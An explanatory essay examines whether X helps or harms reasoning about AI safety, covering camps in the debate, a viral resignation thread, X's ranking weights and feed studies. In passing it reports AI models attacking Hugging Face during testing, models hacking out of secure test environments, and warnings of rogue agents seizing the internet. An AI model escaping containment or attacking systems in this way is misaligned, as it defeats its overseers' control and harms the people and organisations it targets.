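# Does X (formerly Twitter) help or harm reasoning about AI safety?

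## X as a main venue for arguing about AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Part of it is alignment research, a technical field in which people try to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend. The rest is an argument over how large the danger is and what companies and governments should do about it. Much of that argument happens on X, the social network called Twitter until 2023, and participants disagree about whether X helps them think. Some say that news and corrections travel faster there than anywhere else, while others say that it rewards insults and drives out careful thought.

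X competes with slower venues. Researchers publish technical results as papers, and much of the writing on alignment appears on LessWrong, a long-form discussion forum, and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Newsletters fall between these and X. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes roundups, regular posts that collect, quote and comment on recent items, many of them from X. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* does something similar for a single event, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test. The most obvious difference between the venues is length. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a 32-minute read on LessWrong, argues that superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at everything) will probably kill everyone if researchers build it with today's methods. An X thread that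 spread a similar warning much more widely in September 2026 is about 340 words long.

Most participants belong to one of a few overlapping camps. Alignment researchers, many of whom work for the companies that build the most capable systems, mostly think the danger is real but can be reduced. People who think advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe are called "doomers", often with hostility, and many of them want an international halt. Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few limits, and some use the label e/acc, for "effective accelerationism". Skeptics doubt that current methods lead to human-level AI and would rather talk about the harm AI does now.

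"Does X help?" is hard to answer as a single question. Epistemics, meaning how well a person or group forms, tests and corrects its beliefs, has several parts, and X could improve one while damaging another. Four matter here:

- how soon people learn facts, such as a resignation or an accident in testing;
- how soon they correct errors;
- how fairly they understand the views they reject;
- how much sustained reasoning they do, of the kind that takes more than a few paragraphs to write down.

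A user could hear of every event within minutes and still believe that the other camp consists of fools.

### How central X is

Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (September 10, 2026) describes X as a platform where the people who make AI news also debate it, explain it and sometimes break it before other media report it. News of model releases, papers, demos and job moves spreads there as it happens. Executives have joined the researchers there: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opened an account in July 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta returned to one that had been mostly inactive since 2009. Researchers at Chinese laboratories use X to reach readers abroad.

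The report relies on examples and does not measure how much of the argument takes place on X rather than elsewhere. It also gives reasons not to overstate X's importance. AI enthusiasts make up a tiny part of X's users, and Meta's rival network Threads had more daily mobile users in January 2026, 141.5 million against 125 million. AI researchers were already an influential group on the network when Elon Musk bought it, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the race that followed began among people who already had connections there. Reece (2025) suggested in a short blog post that they stay because they would meet only criticism on more open platforms, and called the result "information bubbles".

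The most detailed picture of who argues on X comes from Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, which they posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Brooks picked about 50 accounts by hand as a seed, all of which Brooks considered serious about AI. From there Brooks followed the links of who follows whom and gave each account an authority score, which rises when other high-scoring accounts follow it. An AI model read up to 1,000 posts per account to check that the account really dealt with AI. Brooks dropped organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. For the top 740 or so accounts Brooks then collected about 400,000 posts, none older than March 2023, had an AI model summarize each account's views, and grouped the summaries. Five worldviews came out. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means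 AI that matches people across most tasks; P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

| Group | Core belief | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is 5 to 10 years off; the risks are catastrophic but manageable | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, safety institutes |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default | An international moratorium |
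| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power leads to AGI; safety is engineering along the way | Huge data centers, fast release of products |
| Open Source Democratizers | A few closed companies with all the power are the greater danger | Openly released models, rules for uses and not for the technology |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models lack basic parts of intelligence | Stricter evaluation, attention to present harms |

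The list is a useful guide to the range of opinion, but Brooks's choices shaped it. An account that nobody near the seed follows gets a low score however active it is, so a different 50 seed accounts could have produced a different map. The filter for the quality of AI discussion probably removed e/acc accounts, since it would tend to exclude people who argue mainly in memes and jokes. The cap at 300,000 followers excludes the people most outsiders hear from. The AI labels may also mislead, because a grouping method returns groups whether or not their members form real camps, and it puts someone who posts about both audits and extinction in only one group. Brooks reports no check of the labels by human readers. The map also cannot show how central X is, because Brooks started from X accounts. A count of the sites that people link to is slightly better evidence. Among sites about AI, the Alignment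 Forum ranked fifth and Mowshowitz's newsletter thirteenth. That count combines X with the two forums and Substack newsletters, but it suggests that people who argue in short posts also share long texts.

Dupuis also compared two networks whose users had left X for political reasons, Bluesky on the left and Truth Social on the right. Starting from about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts, Dupuis used GPT-5 to extract claims and their tone from 10,000 posts on each network. The headline result, that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI against 15% on Truth Social, is doubtful. Two days after publication, a reader, Jonny Spicer, pointed out that the graph in the same post appeared to show 64% of Bluesky claims as "somewhat negative" and only 15% as "very negative", with a larger very negative share on Truth Social. Dupuis agreed that this was worth pointing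 out and called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory". Dupuis had already warned that the Truth Social data were thin, that the two sets had gone through different amounts of filtering, and that GPT-5 sometimes read sarcastic posts literally.

Dupuis still stands by one finding, that Bluesky had almost no favorable posts about AI. A search by hand also found almost none. Bluesky users mostly ridiculed safety concerns too, while some Truth Social users cited doomers in good faith. These findings fit Reece's explanation of why AI researchers have stayed on X, though neither Reece nor Dupuis asked any of them.

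### The Coxon thread

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His first post accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He gave his reasons in six more posts. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they say so more openly in private than to the press. According to Coxon, many people at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff have but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, and thought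 that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He ended by asking other researchers to speak up.

Coxon's colleagues answered within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Many accelerationists would call Hubinger a doomer for the 10% estimate. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks also said researchers have no reliable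 way to align AI systems, and pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure test environments. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies are the best evidence in the episode for X's speed. The Associated Press asked Coxon, Anthropic and OpenAI for comment but had no answer when it published (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). X users could read the views of two senior Anthropic researchers the same night. The resignation itself is weaker evidence. Axios credits posts by two employees with setting off the whole news cycle, but Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* credits the Wall Street Journal with the first report. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*,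 reports that skeptics found the Journal's story ran 18 minutes before the thread. If so, Coxon had arranged the coverage in advance, and a newspaper was slightly ahead of X.

The opening post had more than 115 million views on September 9, 169 million on September 13 and, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), 173 million on September 25. Views can outnumber readers. X's *About view counts* explains that someone who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone adds two views, and that authors add to the count by looking at their own posts. X's default feed, For You, also shows people posts they didn't ask to see. The Associated Press nevertheless wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million "people". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) includes a screenshot-like copy of the post that shows 791,000 likes and 19,900 replies beside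 the 169 million views, so fewer than one view in 200 led to a like. The 169 million views are for the opening post alone, which makes the accusation in some 40 words without giving any of the argument for it.

News organizations and politicians responded to the thread immediately. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) was out by the next morning. By September 13, Coxon had given a Sunday television interview, the basis for ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Johnston, a critic of the campaign against AI safety advocates that followed the thread, cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that AI gained more salience with the American public in a week than in the whole previous year. Salience is how much an issue is on people's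 minds, so a rise in it is compatible with any opinion about AI, including the view that Coxon is wrong.

The heads of the AI companies also responded. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlights its warning that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet in as little as six months. A day later, Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. paddo points out that they still differed, since Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, while Coxon had floated a temporary ban on improving them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also endorsed work on ways to pace development, according to Johnston.

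Support for slowing AI development was already building inside the companies before Coxon's thread, so the thread can't be credited with all this. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow the pace deliberately, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had endorsed voluntary slowdowns and binding rules two days before Coxon posted. The thread may have affected the timing of the chief executives' statements more than their views.

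Corrections did not keep up with the news, even on the simple question of how long Coxon had been in the job. In the opening post, Coxon mentioned three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic" but did not say how the time was divided. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied with surprise at such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". In the interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said four months. On September 13 paddo was still reporting both figures, along with a July starting date, which would rule out four months. Bremmer's reply had about 20,000 views in Osterhout's copy, so most people who saw the original post probably never saw the question raised.

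Coxon's thread spread more widely than earlier ones had. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. paddo attributes the difference to colleagues' public confirmation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points to a public that had since turned against data centers, and to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and make it seem more plausible still by repeating it. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to trust Coxon more than Leike or Sharma.

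It is also no reason to trust Coxon less. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) compares the affair to a prank in which students raised a false alarm about a computer virus and could not retract it once the panic had begun. The comparison works only if Coxon's alarm is false, which is the point in dispute. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous".

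Readers quickly learned that senior people at Anthropic fear AI could kill everyone, though this was less new than it seemed. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Whether the fear is justified is a separate question, and Axios' editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Blue Rose measured attention, not whether beliefs became more accurate. Measuring accuracy would have required asking people what they believed before and after the thread and comparing their answers with some standard. Someone who had never thought about extinction and now gives it a 10% chance because Hubinger does has adopted the estimate without most of the knowledge behind it, because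 the replies on X contained only a small part of what Hubinger knows.

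## What X's ranking of posts rewards

X opens on the For You feed, whose ranking determines which arguments about AI reach people who don't follow the author. X has published parts of the feed's code since 2023, and the 2026 releases are detailed enough to trace a post from publication to a user's screen.

### From post to feed

X (2026) described the sequence when it released code in May, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August code, adds many of the numbers. When a user opens the feed, the system goes through these steps:

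1. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts by strangers, a model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.
3. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes in the user's recent reactions. X adapted it from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For each candidate it estimates how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on.
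4. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes, reports and clicks on "not interested" have negative ones.
5. It adjusts the scores, for instance by multiplying those of strangers' posts by 0.75 and marking down an author's second and third posts. It then selects 50 posts and, after further checks, shows 35.

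A post's score for a given user is weight(like) × P(like) + weight(reply) × P(reply) and so on, where P is the predicted probability of that reaction. X listed 15 reactions in May, and the August code has about sixty predictions. None of the 15 concerns whether a post is true or whether the user will be glad to have read it. The score also ignores the tone of a reaction, so a reply that calls the author an idiot counts as much as one that thanks the author, and quoting a post to mock it still counts as a quote.

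The adjustments disadvantage corrections, because people usually correct a post by replying. The 0.75 multiplier applies to replies and reposts even when they come from accounts the user follows. According to Mick's thread on the early December 2026 release, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the only posts For You takes from strangers are original ones. This may partly explain why Ian Bremmer's reply to Coxon reached so few of the people who saw the original post.

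The share of posts from followed accounts varies a lot. In February 2026 Jonathan Stray, who studies ranking systems at UC Berkeley, had an AI agent count the posts in Stray's own feed, and 16% came from followed accounts. Two other people got 5% and 11%. Mowshowitz got 27% in April and 37% some months later, after X had given more weight to people who follow each other. These are single counts by a few heavy users, but they are well below the 50% figure that the company used to give.

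CSMaP, a research center at New York University, found that X's 2023 release lacked key parameters and the trained models. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports similar complaints about the January 2026 release. The May release included a trained model, but only a miniature one. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026) reports that X did not release the working weights until August 13. Outsiders still cannot recompute anyone's feed, because they lack the data on what users did and whom they follow.

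### A careful post and a dunk

The best-known weights come from the 2023 release. *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author answers. X has since replaced them, but they show how such a formula can favor a dunk, a post that mocks someone before the author's own audience. Suppose that out of 1,000 people who see a careful post about a new alignment paper, 40 like it, 10 repost it and 2 reply. A dunk on the same paper gets 20 likes, 5 reposts and 15 replies, and its author answers 3 of the replies. With these made-up counts standing in for the predicted probabilities, the scores per 1,000 views are:

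| Reaction | Weight in 2023 | Careful post | Dunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 |
| Repost | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 2 × 13.5 = 27 | 15 × 13.5 = 202.5 |
| Reply answered by the author | 75 | 0 | 3 × 75 = 225 |
| Total | | 57 | 442.5 |

The dunk has half as many likes as the careful post but scores almost eight times as much. About half of the dunk's score comes from the three replies that its author answered.

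The August 2026 weights shrink that lead. A like still counts 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply counts only 5, and X's May list of reactions has no entry for answered replies. The careful post now scores 40 and the dunk 90. Negative reactions can reverse the order. A "not interested" click subtracts 43.2 points under the August weights, so if two people in a thousand clicked it on the dunk and nobody did on the careful post, the dunk would drop to 3.6. But the system scores each post separately for each user, so a dunk could rank low for the people it mocks and still rank high for the people who enjoy it.

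X makes an exception for people who follow each other. It adds 15 to the reply weight for an original post by a mutual, which raises the weight to 20, above its 2023 level. AI researchers probably follow each other more than most users do. If all the replies in the example came from mutuals, the careful post would score 70 and the dunk 315.

The weights have changed again since August. Mick, who reads each release with the help of Claude, puts the early December weights at 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a "not interested". X now also labels posts that push people to reply, and says it ignores predicted replies when it ranks those posts. Mick could not confirm that this is in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is, the label might miss dunks, which can draw plenty of replies without asking for any.

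Many commentaries from 2026 repeat the 2023 weights as if they were current. In January, after X published new code without the weights, an X user called Bark said they had read the code and reported that an answered reply counts 75 times as much as a like. That number is from the 2023 list, and Bark misread it. The list gave an answered reply a weight of 75 and a like a weight of 0.5, so the reply counted 150 times as much. In May, Glitchwire made a similar mistake, valuing a reply at 13.5 likes. Mowshowitz noticed that the figures circulating in January matched those of 2023 and seemed to describe the old system.

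*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's ranking multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that reaction. Reports currently have a weight of −234, but a post doesn't lose 234 points when a user reports it, and the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is mistaken. The weight is large because reports are rare, and a rare reaction needs a large weight to have any influence.

Mowshowitz's experience fits the arithmetic. He writes that he has found the formula for going viral a few times, and that it always involved being at least a little toxic and leaving room for people to tell him he was wrong. Much good writing, including his own long posts, doesn't do that. His account is one writer's memory of a handful of posts, and he gives no count of toxic posts that didn't go viral.

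### The dispute over links

Papers and essays reach X as links, so it matters a great deal to researchers whether the ranking demotes posts with links. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, denied in 2026 that it does and said X had fixed the problem the year before. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, objected that the statement Bier was relying on instead said that X finds it hard to judge the quality of a linked page and wants each post to stand alone. Silver pointed to a New York Times post that linked to the newspaper's reporting on Iran. It had 94 likes and 33 reposts after 45 minutes, though the account has 53 million followers.

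Bier answered that the article was behind a paywall and that a post almost nobody can use will naturally rank low. Another user, Alan Cole, replied that a link is valuable because it backs up a claim, and that the many subscribers on X can follow it. Cole added that accounts chasing engagement still cite the big newspapers for credibility but have learned to leave out the link. That habit harms arguments about AI safety, because a reader who gets only someone's summary of a paper can't easily check it.

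Mowshowitz grants that Bier's denial may be nominally true but thinks the ranking lowers the reach of posts with links in practice, since someone who leaves X to read an essay stops reacting to posts. Philippe Lemoine concluded from a small test that X limited the reach of posts with links around 2023, later cut it to almost nothing, and dropped the explicit penalty in spring or summer 2025. He says these posts still do poorly for the indirect reason Mowshowitz gives, but a few now go viral.

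Lemoine's account fits the other evidence best. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* that, in data from February 2023, heavy use of links was associated with a larger loss of visibility than the use of photos or GIFs. The guides to the August 2026 code mention no penalty for links, but a post earned only 0.2 points when someone opened its link, compared with 5 for a reply. So Bier can be right that no rule targets links, and Silver and Mowshowitz can still be right about the results. The 20 points for copying a link are a separate matter because they reward sharing the X post itself. They could even help careful posts, which people have reason to send to colleagues.

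Mick found that X has also built a 70% penalty, currently switched off, for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow that get far more link clicks than usual. If X switched it on, it could make matters worse by demoting posts that send unusually many readers to a paper.

### What the feed shows people

The posts people see depend on whom they follow and how they behave, as well as on X's code, so researchers have studied real users' feeds. The main studies are about US politics, and their data predate the 2026 ranking.

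*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the For You and chronological feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers collected both feeds at the same moment and asked the users about the posts. In the For You feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. Reordering the posts by what users said they wanted reduced hostility, but might also have shown users less from the other side.

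Efstratiou and colleagues used the same data to study which accounts gained visibility. They matched 188 left-leaning users with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many of them saw each account in either feed. Right-leaning accounts gained in the For You feed, but the advantage disappeared once the analysis allowed for how agitating their posts were and whether Musk had interacted with them. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility, while accounts that posted more about politics lost it, so the gains seem to have come from tone rather than topic. These findings are correlations, and they rely on an AI model's judgments of which posts were agitating, which agreed only moderately well with those of the one researcher who checked 200 posts.

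Replies seem to influence X's ranking more than their number would suggest. Ziv Epstein of Stanford and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024, along with a questionnaire about their values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts matched users' values, while the algorithm tended to amplify posts that clashed with them. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but users often replied to posts they disliked and were then shown more like them. An alignment researcher who patiently corrects accelerationists in the replies could have the same effect on their own feed as someone who insults them.

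Bier, who had left the job by then, responded on August 18 that this was no longer true. He agreed that angry replies had been the largest source of ragebait, but said that X had since given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code instead adds 15 to a weight of 5, which only quadruples it. Bier did not explain in his post how X measured ragebait, and no independent study has tested whether it fell.

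Studies disagree on whether ranking by engagement separates people with different views. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment outside X in which participants could click on news stories in a ranked list and highlight the ones they chose. People with extreme views highlighted more. When the ranking rewarded highlights strongly and gave each political side its own list, participants clicked on more extreme stories and the two sides' choices grew less alike. But Efstratiou and colleagues found that on X in 2023, the For You feeds of left- and right-leaning users had more accounts in common than their chronological feeds did. X's ranking may show people more posts from the other side, though angrier ones.

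### Effects on opinions and on hostility

X's ranking can affect users' political views as well as what they see. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the For You or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to For You shifted toward conservative positions on several issues and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. Users who moved from For You to the chronological feed did not shift back. For You had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off.

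The 4.7% figure measures which issues people consider important. The experiment found no significant change in which party they identified with or in affective polarization, the dislike of people in the opposing camp. *Notable links* (2026), a blog post on this kind of finding, therefore goes too far when it says 4.7% is more than enough to swing an election.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports two other experiments, which did change affective polarization. During the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Users who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more felt about 2 degrees colder.

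*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit over six months. Some moved up posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, others replaced political posts, and one added news from credible sources. Together, the rankings made participants warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, which narrowed the gap between the two by 1.5 degrees. Their effect on the combined index of polarization was only 0.027 standard deviations.

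These results conflict less than they seem to. Switching to the chronological feed removes the ranking but leaves all the hostile posts from accounts a user follows, and Milli and colleagues found that the two feeds differed by only 8 to 10 percentage points in anger and attacks. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts directly. X may also have changed between 2023 and 2024, or the campaign may have made people more responsive.

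Stray and colleagues also tested knowledge of the news and found no improvement, even among users who got extra news in their feeds. That may matter more to the question of whether X helps people reason than the small change in feelings does. With a less hostile feed, users' time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day.

### From party politics to AI researchers

None of these studies sampled AI researchers. The scoring is most likely to apply to discussion of AI safety, because a reply about extinction risk earns the same points as a reply about immigration. The advantage of agitating posts probably applies too, since it did not depend on the posts being political. Musk's attention may matter even more in this field, because he runs an AI company and takes part in the debate.

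Effects on opinions are less likely to transfer to experts, who read papers and already know many of their opponents' arguments. Journalists and officials who follow the debate on X are more like the people in these experiments. The accounts a researcher follows may also affect what they see more than the ranking does. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) used 18 automated accounts during the 2022 midterm elections and found that the accounts they followed affected the political slant of what they saw more than the algorithm did. The automated accounts never liked or replied to anything, though, so the algorithm had little to learn from.

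Effects on hostility are the hardest to predict. Most Americans have had feelings about the two parties for years, while the camps in the AI debate are new, so feelings toward doomers or accelerationists could shift more easily. But many members of these camps work in the same buildings, and knowing each other personally could keep their feelings steady. An experiment like that of Piccardi and colleagues could test this, but recruiting enough participants would be hard. They needed more than 1,200 people to detect a change of 2 degrees, and Brooks's map of the people who argue seriously about AI on X has only about 740 accounts.

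## Whether arguing on X harms careful reasoning

Without such an experiment, the case that X damages researchers' thinking rests mostly on what current and former users say. Many of them write on LessWrong, where people often advise each other to stay off X.

### The case for staying away

In June 2024, LessWrong users discussed whether more of them should join X to improve the debate about AI. One objected that X trains people to seek social approval in a fast loop of posting, seeing how others react, and posting again. The objector said that regular readers start to think the way the posts are written, in short, vague, reactive thoughts that lose their context and turn toward status and who is fighting whom. The objector thought alignment researchers should be especially careful because their work depends on unusually clear thinking. These habits were a bigger worry for the objector than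 wasted time, and the objector thought that influence on X rarely justified the downsides for other people either.

Several commenters replied that people could use X without picking up its habits. A researcher could think and write elsewhere and use X only to share the result. The objector agreed that this would do less harm because it avoids the rapid back-and-forth. Another user recommended writing long posts, keeping most of one's social life off X, and staying courteous while opponents are nasty, on the theory that the reasonable side wins in the end. A commenter who avoids X would advise policy workers only to use discretion. That exception makes sense because officials and journalists follow the debate there, so a policy worker who leaves loses more than a theorist does.

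Few people may see the results of either way of using X safely, because the ranking favors replies over links. Using X just to share work also requires that people publish elsewhere. In *Why is a significant amount of content by some rationality adjacent people only posted on X/Twitter?*, a LessWrong user complains that many don't. The post mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. A researcher who stays off X misses some of his arguments.

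Some LessWrong users go further and say that all real thinking on the internet happens in essays, and that anyone whose posts are worth reading also writes essays. Even a user who hates social media thought this was a little overstated, since good comments, podcasts and forecasting sites also contain real thinking. The same user compared hostile posts to a barometer, which people can use to predict a storm without caring how it works. A badly argued post about AI safety can likewise help predict how its author will vote.

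One LessWrong user feared that the fights on X between safety advocates and accelerationists were turning into a culture war, and that safety advocates cared too much about this subject to ignore provocation as they had in earlier fights. The user proposed that safety advocates correct a bad argument against accelerationists whenever they would have corrected the same argument against their own side. Outsiders could check whether people follow this rule by counting how often they correct their allies, which makes it more useful than a general call for civility.

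All of this is testimony from people who like long forum posts. Some had already left X, and people who think X sharpened their reasoning had little reason to join the discussion. One user estimated that 70 to 90% of the people they respect become angrier and less thoughtful on X, but that is an impression. An essay someone revised for days will also look more thoughtful than a post they typed on a phone, even if their thinking hasn't changed.

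Critics have found it harder to give specific examples than to make the general complaint. By one account, Yudkowsky once asked a critic to name a recent bad post of his, and the critic couldn't find an especially bad one. Another critic, who runs a security software company, blamed Yudkowsky's reposts. During the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, Yudkowsky had reposted a claim that auditors tick one box for companies that use CrowdStrike's software and give everyone else a long and expensive inspection. The critic called this plainly false. Someone else who knew such audits thought it exaggerated something real, because companies do buy CrowdStrike partly to make audits easier. Two knowledgeable people needed several long comments to get that far, and few people would check a post they scroll past that carefully.

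LessWrong also rewards writers for winning approval, since readers vote on posts and comments. Some users complain that this voting encourages people to defend what they already believe. But LessWrong readers vote separately on whether a comment is good and whether they agree with it, while a like on X can mean either.

### Five days of threads about LessWrong

Over five days, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher at MIT, posted threads on X criticizing LessWrong as unwelcoming to people with academic training. His main example was his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), developed with Stuart Russell and others. In CIRL, a person and a robot both work toward the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell had meant CIRL as a language for analyzing alignment problems. He said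 that for ten years LessWrong readers had sought him out to explain that it didn't solve alignment, though he had never claimed it did.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that the site had more than 100 posts about CIRL and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He said readers were responding to Russell, who had promoted CIRL in much stronger terms, and that Hadfield-Menell had never posted a clarification on LessWrong.

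People who followed the argument could learn a lot from it. Lawrence Chan, who had worked in the same Berkeley lab as Hadfield-Menell, confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had explained his view in person several times and in an interview. Chan also listed papers from the lab that treated CIRL as an algorithm, so the misunderstanding was not confined to LessWrong. Habryka talked to another former member of the lab and understood a point he had missed in a related paper. One onlooker, who had judged the whole lab by Russell's public statements, decided to look at its work again.

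The argument also went wrong in ways that fit the case against X. Hadfield-Menell remarked that in academia it doesn't usually matter who wrote a paper, and the two men then spent much of the exchange arguing about whether this is true, with both consulting chatbots. In a later thread, Hadfield-Menell summed up Habryka's position as "actually, it's good you felt unwelcome b/c you deserved it", which Habryka had not said. Habryka spent over an hour on a summary that conceded several points. Hadfield-Menell declined to read it because it began by disputing a general claim about academia that he said he hadn't made, and Habryka responded with an insult.

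They never settled what share of LessWrong readers judge a paper partly by what its authors say elsewhere, a factual question at the center of the dispute. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, guessed about 25%, and Habryka guessed at least 95%. They would have learned more about this from a short survey on the forum than from another day of posts.

X is only partly to blame for this misunderstanding, which began in offices and at conferences. Hadfield-Menell found those conversations exhausting too, although he says that people often eventually changed their minds. But X made it easy, as Habryka complained, to restart the argument each day with a new summary of what the other side had said, addressed to followers who might not have read the original.

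The exchange was also long. An edited copy on LessWrong runs to about 27,000 words, and it leaves out an earlier day of argument. On X, the exchange was hard to follow in order because replies split into branches, and many readers said they had found it informative but had missed key parts. The LessWrong copy put the branches in sequence, repeated the post that each one answered and moved side remarks to footnotes. But an editor chose which replies to keep, and the copy appeared on the site that Hadfield-Menell was criticizing.

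Moving the exchange made it readable but couldn't undo the misreadings in it. The argument on X may also have affected voting on LessWrong. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, had linked to an old LessWrong comment in which Yudkowsky dismissed an idea by citing "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". The comment had a low score before the argument and a higher one afterward, and Kulveit guessed that people had voted mostly for tribal reasons.

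### The Erdős correction

Arguing on X worked better for correcting a plain error of fact. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that this was a serious misrepresentation. Bloom lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted his post within days.

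Bloom could answer Weil directly because both were on X. The correction probably spread partly because it embarrassed OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who leads OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, joined in the criticism. X rewards posts that mock others, and this can help a correction spread when a famous company made the error.

But this error was unusually easy to correct, because one person knew exactly what the list meant and anyone could look up the papers. Nobody can speak with that kind of authority about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Even a successful correction can mislead people. Anyone who concluded from this episode that AI couldn't do original mathematics was soon proved wrong, because AI has since solved famous open problems.

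### The campaign against safety advocates

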